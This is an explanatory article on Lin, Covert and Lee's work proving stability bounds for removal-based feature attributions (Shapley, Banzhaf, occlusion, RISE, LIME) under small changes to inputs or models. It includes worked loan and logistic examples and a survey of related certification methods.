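# Lin, Covert and Lee on the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions

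## Scoring features by removing them, and why the scores were doubted

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) studied how much these scores can change when the inputs or the model change slightly. They focused on methods that compute the scores by withholding inputs and recording how the prediction changes. They proved that, under certain conditions on the model and the data, the scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs or the model. In their experiments, penalizing large weights during training, a common practice, made the scores more stable.

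Lin and Covert contributed equally, and all the work took place at the University of Washington. Lee is the Boeing Endowed Professor of Computer Science there, according to the Lee Lab's *CV* page. Lin is a doctoral student in Lee's group, and Covert, a former student of hers, is a researcher at OpenAI, according to their own pages.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan from two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant has ever missed a payment and whether they carry high debt. The model gives 0.1 to someone with neither problem, 0.3 to someone who has only missed a payment, 0.2 to someone who only has high debt, and 0.8 to someone with both. The features interact, since together they add 0.7 to the estimate but separately they add only 0.2 and 0.1. An applicant who gets the 0.8 may want to know how much of it comes from the debt, and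 an attribution is an attempt to quantify that amount.

Gradient-based methods score a feature by the slope of the model's output, which is how fast the prediction rises or falls as the feature changes slightly. Removal-based methods withhold the feature and compare predictions. The results can differ a lot. If debt were a dollar amount and the estimated risk levelled off at large debts, the slope for a very indebted applicant would be close to zero, but withholding the debt could still lower the estimate substantially. Gradient-based methods also require a differentiable model whose internals the user can access, while removal only requires running the model on chosen inputs, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks.

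Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 existing methods into one framework that defines each method by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain (such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise each feature's influence. Lin and colleagues consider only single predictions, so the methods they study differ only in how they remove features and how they summarise each feature's influence.

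### Removing a feature

Most models cannot run with a blank where a value should be, so something has to fill the gap. Write $x$ for the input, $S$ for the set of features kept, $\bar S$ for the features withheld, and $f(x_S)$ for the prediction when only the kept features are available. The three removal methods that Lin and colleagues analyse all average the model's output over some distribution $q$ of replacement values:

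$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\bar S} \sim q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

Baseline removal replaces the removed features with fixed values, such as zeros or grey pixels. Marginal removal draws the replacement values from the data without regard to the kept features. Conditional removal draws them from the values that occur alongside the kept features.

The choice of removal method can change a feature's score, even for the same model and applicant. For the applicant with both problems, withholding the debt with "no high debt" as the baseline lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose 30% of all applicants have high debt, but 80% of those who have missed a payment do. Marginal removal then gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, and conditional removal gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The drop is therefore 0.5 with the baseline, 0.35 with marginal removal and 0.1 with conditional removal.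 The conditional drop is small because the missed payment already makes high debt likely, so withholding the debt removes little information.

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal. They prove that it is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that respects the laws of probability under the true data distribution. Baseline and marginal removal can combine values that never occur together, and the scores then depend on the model's outputs for inputs that will never occur in use. But the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, especially with many features, and a bad estimate introduces its own errors. KernelSHAP, a popular tool for Shapley values, uses marginal removal.

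### From predictions to scores

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets to keep, over a million for 20 features, and a scoring rule has to reduce all those predictions to $d$ numbers. Occlusion, or leave-one-out, is the cheapest rule. It compares the full prediction with the prediction when one feature is missing:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{D \setminus \{i\}})$$

where $D$ is the set of all features and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$.

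The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee built their SHAP method on it in 2017. The rule imagines revealing the features one at a time and averages what feature $i$ adds over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big)$$

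The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The Banzhaf value averages the same differences but counts every set equally:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \ni i} \big(f(x_S) - f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}})\big)$$

where the sum now runs over the sets that include feature $i$.

RISE, a method for images, takes the mean prediction over the sets that include the feature and subtracts nothing. When each feature has an even chance of staying in, the formula is:

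$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \ni i} f(x_S)$$

For the applicant with both problems, occlusion with baseline removal gives the missed payment a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the debt a score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two possible orders. The missed payment adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. The debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3.

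| Scoring rule | Missed payment | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Shapley | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Banzhaf | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

The Shapley scores add up to 0.7, the gap between the full prediction and the prediction with nothing known. Shapley scores always add up to this gap, a property game theorists call efficiency. The occlusion scores add up to more than that because occlusion credits the interaction, worth 0.4, in full to both features, while the Shapley value splits it between them. Occlusion scores can also be too low. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone changes almost nothing, so both get scores near zero. The Banzhaf value matches the Shapley value here only because there are two features. With three, the Shapley value weights the four possible sets of other features by 1/3,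 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, while the Banzhaf value weights each by 1/4, so the Banzhaf scores need not add up to the gap. RISE gives a positive score even to a feature that has no effect, as long as the predictions are positive, so its scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

LIME takes a less direct route. It fits a simple additive model to the predictions on feature sets, by weighted regression, and uses the fitted coefficients as scores. In the limit of unlimited samples it chooses coefficients $\beta_0, \dots, \beta_d$ to minimise

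$$R(\beta) + \sum_{S} w(S)\,\Big(f(x_S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j\Big)^2$$

where the outer sum runs over all feature sets, $w(S)$ is the weight on each set and $R$ is an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, particular weights turn LIME into three of the four rules above, all but RISE. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value. Weight only on the full set and the sets missing one feature gives occlusion, and a third weighting, heaviest on very small and very large sets, gives the Shapley value. So LIME is closer to a family of scoring rules than to a single rival of the others, and what holds for one setting of LIME may fail for another.

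### Evidence that the scores were fragile

People use attributions to check models and sometimes to guide decisions. A doctor might examine the part of a scan that got the highest scores. If the high scores fell elsewhere on another scan that looked identical and had the same diagnosis, the doctor would have good reason to distrust both sets of scores.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that small changes to an image's pixels can move its attribution without changing the predicted label. They searched for such changes in 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, taking up to 300 small steps to move the attribution as much as possible. In one case they shifted the high scores from a truck to the cloud above it. They also tried random changes, moving every pixel up or down by 8 units. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring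 pixels then stayed in the top 1,000.

The three methods in the main experiments were simple gradients, integrated gradients (which averages gradients between a reference image and the input) and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network's layers. None of them explicitly removes sets of features, so the result gives reason for caution about removal-based scores but is not direct evidence against them.

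In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) directly tested how much a small change to an input can change its attribution scores. They searched a small neighbourhood of each input for the point with the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input. They applied this test to LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and to LIME, SHAP, occlusion and several gradient-based methods on images of handwritten digits. Adding faint noise to a digit barely altered the network's confidence in its answer but drastically changed the LIME and occlusion scores. Overall, they found the methods that perturb inputs less stable than the gradient-based ones.

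Some of that instability may come from the models. The tabular experiments mostly used random forests, which average many decision trees and whose output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold. If the prediction jumps between two neighbouring inputs, a faithful attribution may have to jump as well. LIME and SHAP also rely on random sampling in practice, and sampling noise divided by a tiny distance can produce a large ratio by itself. The experiments show that users could get unstable scores, but not how much of the instability comes from the method and how much from the model.

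Later measurements also cast doubt on the scores, but they make the practical harm harder to judge. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports average robustness scores for LIME and SHAP on a neural network that are so far below DeepLIFT's that the study left both methods out of its main analysis. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests a different disturbance, sorting numerical features into bins before training. The KernelSHAP scores changed in size by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise, yet the top three features stayed the same throughout. Binning would not have changed a shortlist of important features, but it would have changed what a rejected applicant was told about how much their age counted.

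It is debatable whether attributions should be stable at all. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves point out that a gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and they say the fragility lies in the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every quirk, including its reliance on background noise, whereas someone using the model to learn about the world needs scores that reflect its consistent behaviour. In either case, it would be unreasonable to expect stable scores from a model whose predictions change sharply with small changes to the input, so a sensible guarantee has to depend on how stable the model is.

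### From measurements to guarantees

The Lipschitz constant is the usual measure of that steadiness. A model $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'$$

where $\|x - x'\|_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs. If $L = 2$, two inputs that are 0.05 apart can never get predictions more than 0.1 apart. Most neural networks have such a constant, although it may be very large. A random forest has none, because of its jumps.

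Before 2023, most of the theory concerned gradient attributions, which the Lipschitz constant alone cannot show to be stable. It limits how steep a function is, but the slope can still change abruptly. For example, $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The theory therefore used curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) bounds the change in a gradient attribution by the largest curvature times the distance moved along a surface on which the output stays constant. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a similar bound from the size of the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Neither result applies to methods that only compare predictions.

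There were exceptions. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a Lipschitz guarantee for a continuous variant of LIME, which gets weaker as the model's slopes get steeper. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, came closest to the later paper. For SHAP, RISE and occlusion-type methods, they proved a lower limit on the probability that two nearby inputs drawn from the data get similar attributions, given how often the model itself behaves smoothly. But they assumed that zeros replace the withheld features, which is one kind of baseline removal, so their result doesn't cover marginal or conditional removal. Their guarantee also covers only changes to the input, not to the model, and by then other researchers had altered models so that LIME and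 SHAP no longer revealed a reliance on sensitive features.

Lin and colleagues set out to cover both kinds of change for all three removal methods. Write $\phi(f, x)$ for the whole list of scores that a method gives for model $f$ at input $x$. They wanted constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ for which

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \le C_1\,\|x - x'\|$$

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\| \le C_2\,\|f - f'\|$$

where $x'$ is a changed input, $f'$ is a changed model, and $\|f - f'\|$ is a distance between the two models, such as the largest gap between their predictions. Every scoring rule above except some versions of LIME is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions $f(x_S)$. A proof can therefore proceed in two steps, by limiting how far each of those predictions can move and then working out how much the weights can magnify the movement.

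## When the input changes slightly

Lin and colleagues begin with the predictions on feature sets. Suppose the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the input changes from $x$ to $x'$. With baseline or marginal removal, the replacement values don't depend on the features that stay, so the same replacements go into both inputs. Two completed inputs with the same replacements differ only in the kept features, and their predictions differ by at most $L$ times that difference. Averaging over the replacements can't widen the gap, and the kept features can't have moved further than the whole input. So for every feature set $S$:

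$$|f(x_S) - f(x'_S)| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

A Shapley, Banzhaf or occlusion score is an average of predictions that include the feature minus an average of predictions that leave it out. (For occlusion, each average has only one term.) Each average moves by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|_2$. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, and the score moves by twice that amount. If each of the $d$ scores moves by at most $2L\,\|x-x'\|_2$, the whole list moves by at most $\sqrt d$ times as much in straight-line distance. This is Theorem 1 for baseline and marginal removal:

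$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

RISE doesn't subtract one prediction from another, so its factor is $\sqrt d$ instead of $2\sqrt d$. The theorem gives no formula for LIME, whose weights depend on its settings. Lin and colleagues computed LIME's factor numerically and found it close to the Banzhaf value's at LIME's default settings.

People often score patches of an image rather than single pixels, in which case $d$ is the number of patches. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so $2\sqrt d$ is 56. Dividing the image into 49 patches lowers the factor to 14.

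*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists a bound of this form, with some finite constant, as a property an attribution method may have. It notes that raw gradients lack this property in practice. By Theorem 1, Shapley, Banzhaf, occlusion and RISE scores have it for every model with a finite $L$ when computed with baseline or marginal removal.

### When the replacement values change too

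With conditional removal, a change in the kept features also changes the replacement values. If the lender's model used income, for example, a slightly higher income would mean averaging over a different set of debts.

The proof handles this by splitting the change into two steps. The first step changes the kept features but not the distribution of replacements, which changes the prediction by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|_2$, as before. The second step holds the kept features at their new values and changes the distribution. If the model's output never exceeds $B$ in absolute value (for a probability, $B$ can be 1), this step changes the average prediction by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event.

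That distance could be large even for a tiny change in the input. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that it is at most $M$ times the distance the kept features moved, for some constant $M$ that works for every feature set. Conditional removal then has the same bound as before, with $L + 2BM$ in place of $L$:

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,(L + 2BM)\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and the three removal methods have the same guarantee. Some data distributions have no finite $M$, and then the theorem guarantees nothing for conditional removal. For features that follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the paper derives a usable value:

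$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1}) - \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. This $M$ is large when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

### The bound for a four-feature model

Lin, Covert and Lee test the theorem on synthetic data with four Gaussian features, each with variance 1. The first two have correlation $\rho$ and the others are independent. The probability of a positive label is a logistic function of the features with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, so the second feature has no direct effect on the label.

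The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so a model with exactly these coefficients has

$$L = \frac{\sqrt{5^2 + 0^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}}{4} = \frac{\sqrt{35}}{4} \approx 1.48$$

With four features, $2\sqrt d$ is 4, and the bound for baseline or marginal removal is about 5.9 times the change in the input. These numbers and those in the table below are calculated from the paper's formulas. The paper's own bounds use the coefficients of a trained model, so they will differ slightly.

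If the input moves by 0.1, the list of Shapley scores can move by at most 0.59. But the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so each score lies between −1 and 1, and two lists of four scores can be at most 4 apart. The theorem's bound reaches 4 once the input has moved by about 0.68, which is two thirds of one feature's standard deviation. Beyond that, the theorem adds nothing to the limit already set by the range of the outputs.

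For conditional removal with $B = 1$, the bound also depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | $M$ | Slope from Theorem 1 | Slope from tracking the replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 13.3 | 7.4 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 8.4 |

The scores themselves do not become infinitely sensitive at correlation 1, even though the slope there is infinite. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to looseness in Pinsker's inequality, which they use to estimate the total variation distance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exact distance causes the same problem. At correlation 1 the first two features are always equal, so if the first is 0.3 and the second is missing, the replacement is exactly 0.3. If the first feature changes to 0.301, so does the replacement. The two distributions have no value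 in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, even though the replacement given to the model has changed by only 0.001. The distance would be 1 for any change, however small.

Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved but not how far. The last column of the table also accounts for how far it moves. For this Gaussian data, when the first feature moves by some amount, the replacement for the second shifts by $\rho$ times that amount and keeps the same spread. The completed input therefore moves at most $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ times as far as the kept features, so $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ can replace $L + 2BM$. Conditional removal still has a weaker guarantee than the other two methods, but its bound is at most 41% larger in this example.

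The value $B = 1$ is also larger than necessary for a probability. Subtracting one half from every prediction leaves the Shapley scores unchanged and halves $B$, which lowers the slope at correlation 0.5 from 10.5 to 8.2.

### The synthetic test

Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 samples from this distribution, with the correlation set to 1 except when they varied it. They explained 50 test inputs, then moved each one in random directions, making 50 changes at each of 50 sizes from 0 to 2. At each size they recorded the largest change in the scores, then drew a line above these maxima to estimate how fast the worst observed change grows.

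The observed lines stayed below the theoretical ones for all three removal methods. Conditional removal gave larger changes than baseline or marginal removal. Lin, Covert and Lee also multiplied the trained coefficients, and therefore $L$, by factors from 0.05 to 2, and the observed slope rose in proportion. Raising the correlation from 0 to 1 made the scores less stable under conditional removal, as expected from the theorem. Occlusion, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME gave similar results.

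The proportional rise with $L$ is the most informative of these results. The scores also stayed under the bound, but this is weaker evidence, partly because a proved theorem could only fail here through a mistake in the proof or the code. Also, with $L$ near 1.48, about two thirds of the tested sizes are above 0.68, where the bound is higher than the ceiling of 4 and no possible result could have exceeded it. At correlation 1, the bound for conditional removal is infinite. The models with $L$ cut to a tenth or less provide a better check because their bound for baseline and marginal removal stays below 4 over the whole range.

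The changes were also random, whereas the theorem covers the worst case. Fifty random directions probably include one close to the worst in four dimensions, but almost certainly don't in an image with hundreds of pixels. Random tests on images can therefore show how scores respond to ordinary noise, but not how far a deliberate attacker could move them.

The theorem assumes exact predictions on feature sets, but marginal and conditional removal usually need sampling, which adds an error that doesn't shrink as the two inputs get closer. The paper shows that $2B^2\log(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to keep one such prediction within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability $1-\delta$. If the model outputs a probability, keeping the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples per feature set, and halving the error takes four times as many. In the synthetic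 test, more samples reduced this error but did not change the slope. This supports the suspicion that some of the instability Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured at very small distances came from sampling.

Network verification can distinguish real changes in a feature's score from sampling noise. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values with marginal removal. They split the feature sets into groups, bound the feature's contribution within each group, and keep splitting until the bounds are tight enough. The bounds apply to one fixed input, so they don't limit how much a score can change when the input changes. But if a feature's bounds at two inputs don't overlap, its score has changed. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

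### How loose the bound is

Lin and colleagues call their results conservative, and their bound is loose for a linear model. With baseline removal, a feature's Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion scores in a linear model all equal its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. If the input changes, each score changes by the coefficient times the change in that feature, so the vector of scores changes by at most the largest absolute coefficient times the size of the input change. That is never more than $L\,\|x-x'\|_2$, so the bound's factor of $2\sqrt d$ is unnecessary for linear models. For example, a linear model with coefficients 1.25, 0, 0.75 and 0.25 has the same $L$ as the logistic example, but its scores can move at most 1.25 times as far as the input, while the bound is 5.9 times as far.

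The factor is so large because the proof allows for the two averages in a score to move in opposite directions by the full amount for every feature at once. In most models, predictions with and without a given feature tend to move together, so much of the change cancels.

Still, the factor can't be dropped for all models. Occlusion with baseline removal compares the prediction at $x$ with the predictions at $d$ other points, each missing one feature. When the input changes, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can rise at $x$ while it falls at all the other points. With four features, the scores can then move by $3.7L$ times the input change, close to the theorem's bound of $4L$. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes a related point about a bound that multiplies the model's Lipschitz constant by the explanation's sensitivity to the model's output. That bound holds with equality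 in a one-dimensional example, so it can't be improved in general without further assumptions.

A more promising way to tighten the result is to replace the global $L$ with a local one. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 where the prediction is 0.5 but only about 0.01 where it is 0.99, so a confident prediction can be about 25 times less sensitive to changes in the input than $L$ implies. Lin, Covert and Lee suggest local bounds for particular sizes of change as future work. These bounds would have to cover the inputs with replaced features as well as the original, because removing an important feature can move a confident prediction back to the steep part of the curve.

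For large networks, even the global constant is hard to compute. The paper compares observed changes with the bound's value only in the logistic example. Its neural network experiments instead test whether a lower $L$ goes with steadier scores. So the theorem is more useful for identifying what affects stability than for judging how far to trust a particular score.

### Decision trees and models that are mostly smooth

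Theorem 1 doesn't apply to decision trees, random forests or boosted trees, which are among the most common models for tabular data. Their predictions jump at thresholds, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant $L$.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, attach ranges to the Shapley values of trees, but the ranges cover changes in the training data rather than in the input. Their method keeps the tree's thresholds fixed and calculates how the predictions could change if a few extra training examples with unknown labels landed in its leaves, the end points that each give a single prediction. A leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 predicts 1/3. With one extra case of unknown label, the prediction could be anything from 20/61 to 21/61. Shapley values are weighted sums of the leaf predictions, so ranges for the predictions give ranges for the Shapley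 values.

They tried this on a tree that predicts diabetes, allowing two extra cases. For one patient, whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, the sizes of the scores were 0.137 for glucose (range 0.133 to 0.141), 0.130 for body mass index (0.122 to 0.135) and 0.059 for age (0.053 to 0.073). Glucose and body mass index could therefore swap ranks, but both stay well above age. This helps a doctor who wants to know which features matter most, but the ranges don't cover a slight change in the patient's own glucose reading.

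The probabilistic approach of Khan and colleagues can in principle be more informative about models with jumps. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if the Lipschitz inequality with constant $L$ holds for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of nearby pairs drawn from the data. They measure how *astute* an attribution method is by the share of nearby pairs whose scores are at most $\lambda$ times as far apart as the inputs. For SHAP they prove that this share is at least $1-\beta$ when $\lambda = 2\sqrt d\,L$, the same constant as in Theorem 1. A tree could satisfy the Lipschitz inequality for most pairs, since its output jumps only when the two inputs are on opposite sides of a threshold.

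The drawback is that some pairs of inputs may have no guarantee, and the result doesn't show which ones. $\beta$ is also at least as large as $\alpha$, because SHAP evaluates the model on inputs with features set to zero, and a model that is smooth on real data may be erratic on these. The proof for RISE works only if the model satisfies the inequality for every nearby pair.

Khan and colleagues compared the guaranteed share with the measured share for four types of model, none of them trees, on seven datasets. The guarantee always held, but the guaranteed share was 0.003 to 0.76 below the measured share when averaged over a range of $\lambda$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their "nearby" pairs were also not very near, because the cut-off was the median distance between training points, which includes about half of all pairs. They approximated SHAP with gradients for the neural networks, so that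 part of the test is only indirect evidence about removal.

A separate comparison covered RISE, SHAP and CXPlain, which removes one feature at a time. RISE was the least astute even though its worst-case constant is half as large as SHAP's, so a smaller constant doesn't guarantee steadier scores in practice. RISE probably did worst because it doesn't subtract one prediction from another. A change that raises all the predictions therefore raises every RISE score, while it largely cancels out in the other methods.

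They also point out that LIME for tabular data can be an exception, because it can sort each feature into bins before it computes the scores. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different scores, however smooth the model is.

### Certificates from random smoothing

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies image attributions without a Lipschitz constant, by adding random noise to the image and counting how often the result stays the same. It works with any attribution method. The procedure marks the highest-scoring K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeats this on 100 noisy copies of the image. If a pixel has the same mark in more than 75% of the copies, with allowance for sampling error, the procedure certifies the mark, and otherwise it abstains.

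With their standard settings, a certified mark can't change if the image changes by less than 0.10 in straight-line distance, with 99.9% confidence in the sampling. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image, that is about 0.00026 per value, far too little to see. The certificate covers the marks of the smoothed map but doesn't limit how much the original scores may change. A pixel's score could double without affecting its certificate if the pixel stayed in the top K%.

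Certifying individual pixels may be more useful than Theorem 1 to someone who uses a heat map to see which parts of an image a model relies on, because the theorem bounds the total change in the scores without showing which pixels are reliable. Among the 12 methods tested on five ImageNet models, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels when the methods scored the input image directly. Occlusion did well only when applied to the network's final layer. RISE could do well here despite its poor result in the astuteness tests because certification depends only on the ranking of the scores, which doesn't change when a shift raises them all together.

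Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, also certify what they call stability, but they keep the input and the scores fixed. They hide all the features except those an attribution method selected as important, then check whether the model's predicted class stays the same when a few hidden features are revealed. In one of their examples, the parts of a photograph that LIME selects are enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

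An earlier method by Xue and others (2023) certified that adding up to a given number of features could not change the class. It replaced the model with a smoothed version that averages predictions over randomly hidden features, which gives a known Lipschitz constant. Jin and colleagues object that the certificate then applies to the smoothed model rather than the original, that heavy smoothing reduces accuracy, and that the certified numbers tend to be small. They instead estimate how often a random addition leaves the original model's class unchanged. About 740 random additions are enough to estimate that share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

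This test never compares two inputs, so an explanation could pass it perfectly even if a slightly different photograph got very different scores. A model with a tiny Lipschitz constant could also have very steady scores and still fail the test, if its prediction were so close to the boundary between two classes that a few extra features changed the predicted class.

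## When the model changes

A model can change while the input stays the same. A lender may retrain its model on newer data, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. If the predictions hardly change, an applicant would expect the explanation to hardly change either. Lin and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind in Theorem 2. For the Shapley, Banzhaf or occlusion scores of two models $f$ and $f'$ at the same input:

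$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,\|f - f'\|$$

The factor $2\sqrt d$ arises as in Theorem 1, and for RISE it is again $\sqrt d$. The distance $\|f - f'\|$ is the largest gap between the two models' outputs. With baseline or marginal removal, this is the largest gap over all inputs, including combinations of values that never occur, while with conditional removal it is the largest gap on the data manifold, the set of inputs that can occur under the data distribution.

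The proof is shorter than the one for a changed input. The replacement values depend on the data and the kept features but not on the model, so both models run on the same completed inputs. If their outputs differ by at most 0.01 on each one, the averages also differ by at most 0.01. Conditional removal only creates completed inputs that can occur, so differences between the models on other inputs don't affect it. The proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so Theorem 2 also applies to decision trees and random forests. If the input and the model both change, the sum of the two bounds applies.

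This bound can be loose too. If a new model adds 0.05 to every prediction, the Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion scores don't change, but the list of RISE scores moves by $0.05\sqrt d$, the most that the theorem allows.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a dataset records the same quantity twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant, with values centred on zero. One model is $\sigma(5x_1)$ and the other is $\sigma(5x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. The two models give every real applicant the same prediction. For example, both predict 0.99 at (1, 1).

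With zeros as the baseline, the first model predicts 0.99 when $x_1$ is present and 0.50 when it is removed, whether or not $x_2$ is present. Its Shapley scores are (0.49, 0), while the second model's are (0, 0.49). These scores are 0.70 apart, although both models would give any applicant the same prediction. The difference comes from inputs such as (1, 0), where the first model's output is 0.99 and the second's is 0.50. Marginal removal gives the same scores as the zero baseline if the values are spread symmetrically around zero.

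With conditional removal, either feature reveals the other. Both models then predict 0.99 from either feature alone and 0.50 from neither. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.49 and the other adds nothing, so both models get the scores (0.25, 0.25).

Lin and colleagues use this contrast to split an older requirement in two. *Weak implementation invariance* means that two models get equal scores if their outputs are equal at every conceivable input. All removal-based methods have this property because they use only the model's outputs, but some methods that use a network's internals, such as DeepLIFT, don't. *Strong implementation invariance* means that two models get equal scores if their outputs are equal on the data manifold. Of the three removal methods, only conditional removal has the strong property.

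Lin, Covert and Lee tested this on the four-feature data from their first experiment. They compared two logistic models, one with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with 0, 5, 3 and 1. At correlation 1, where the first two features are identical, the two models' Shapley scores were almost the same under conditional removal but could differ a lot under baseline and marginal removal. As the correlation fell, the advantage of conditional removal shrank. Occlusion, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME behaved similarly.

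The table shows the same decline numerically for the two-feature example. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input being explained is again (1, 1).

| Correlation | Conditional scores of $\sigma(5x_1)$ | Distance to the scores of $\sigma(5x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| 0.75 | (0.32, 0.17) | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | (0.39, 0.10) | 0.41 |
| 0 | (0.49, 0) | 0.70 |

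With baseline or marginal removal, the distance is 0.70 in every row.

Theorem 2 alone can't account for this gradual change. At any correlation below 1, every pair of values can occur, however rarely, so the largest gap on the data manifold jumps from 0 to 1. The bound jumps from 0 to 2.83, which is as far apart as two lists of two scores between −1 and 1 can be. A more general lemma in the paper takes into account how often the models disagree. For any region $\mathcal X'$ of the input space, the two predictions on a feature set satisfy

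$$|f(x_S) - f'(x_S)| \le Q\,\|f-f'\|_{\mathcal X'} + 2B\,(1-Q)$$

where $\|f-f'\|_{\mathcal X'}$ is the largest gap inside the region, $Q$ is the share of completed inputs that fall in it, and $B$ is the largest absolute output, as before. If the gap is at most 0.01 in a region with 90% of the completed inputs, the predictions differ by at most 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209 for $B = 1$. (Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for them the limit is 0.109.) When the correlation is high, conditional removal puts most completed inputs near the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the models nearly agree.

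### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional removal gives half the credit for $\sigma(5x_1)$ to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider such credit a mistake. In their nearly identical example, two binary features are always equal and the model outputs $x_1$. If both features are 1, the unused one gets 0.25 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal.

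Their argument is causal. A model's inputs cause its output, so to measure the effect of some inputs, one should set them by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, as marginal removal does. Observing an input instead also gives information about the others, so the score mixes its effect with theirs. The argument doesn't depend on how the features influence one another in the world, because it concerns only the numbers that go into the model.

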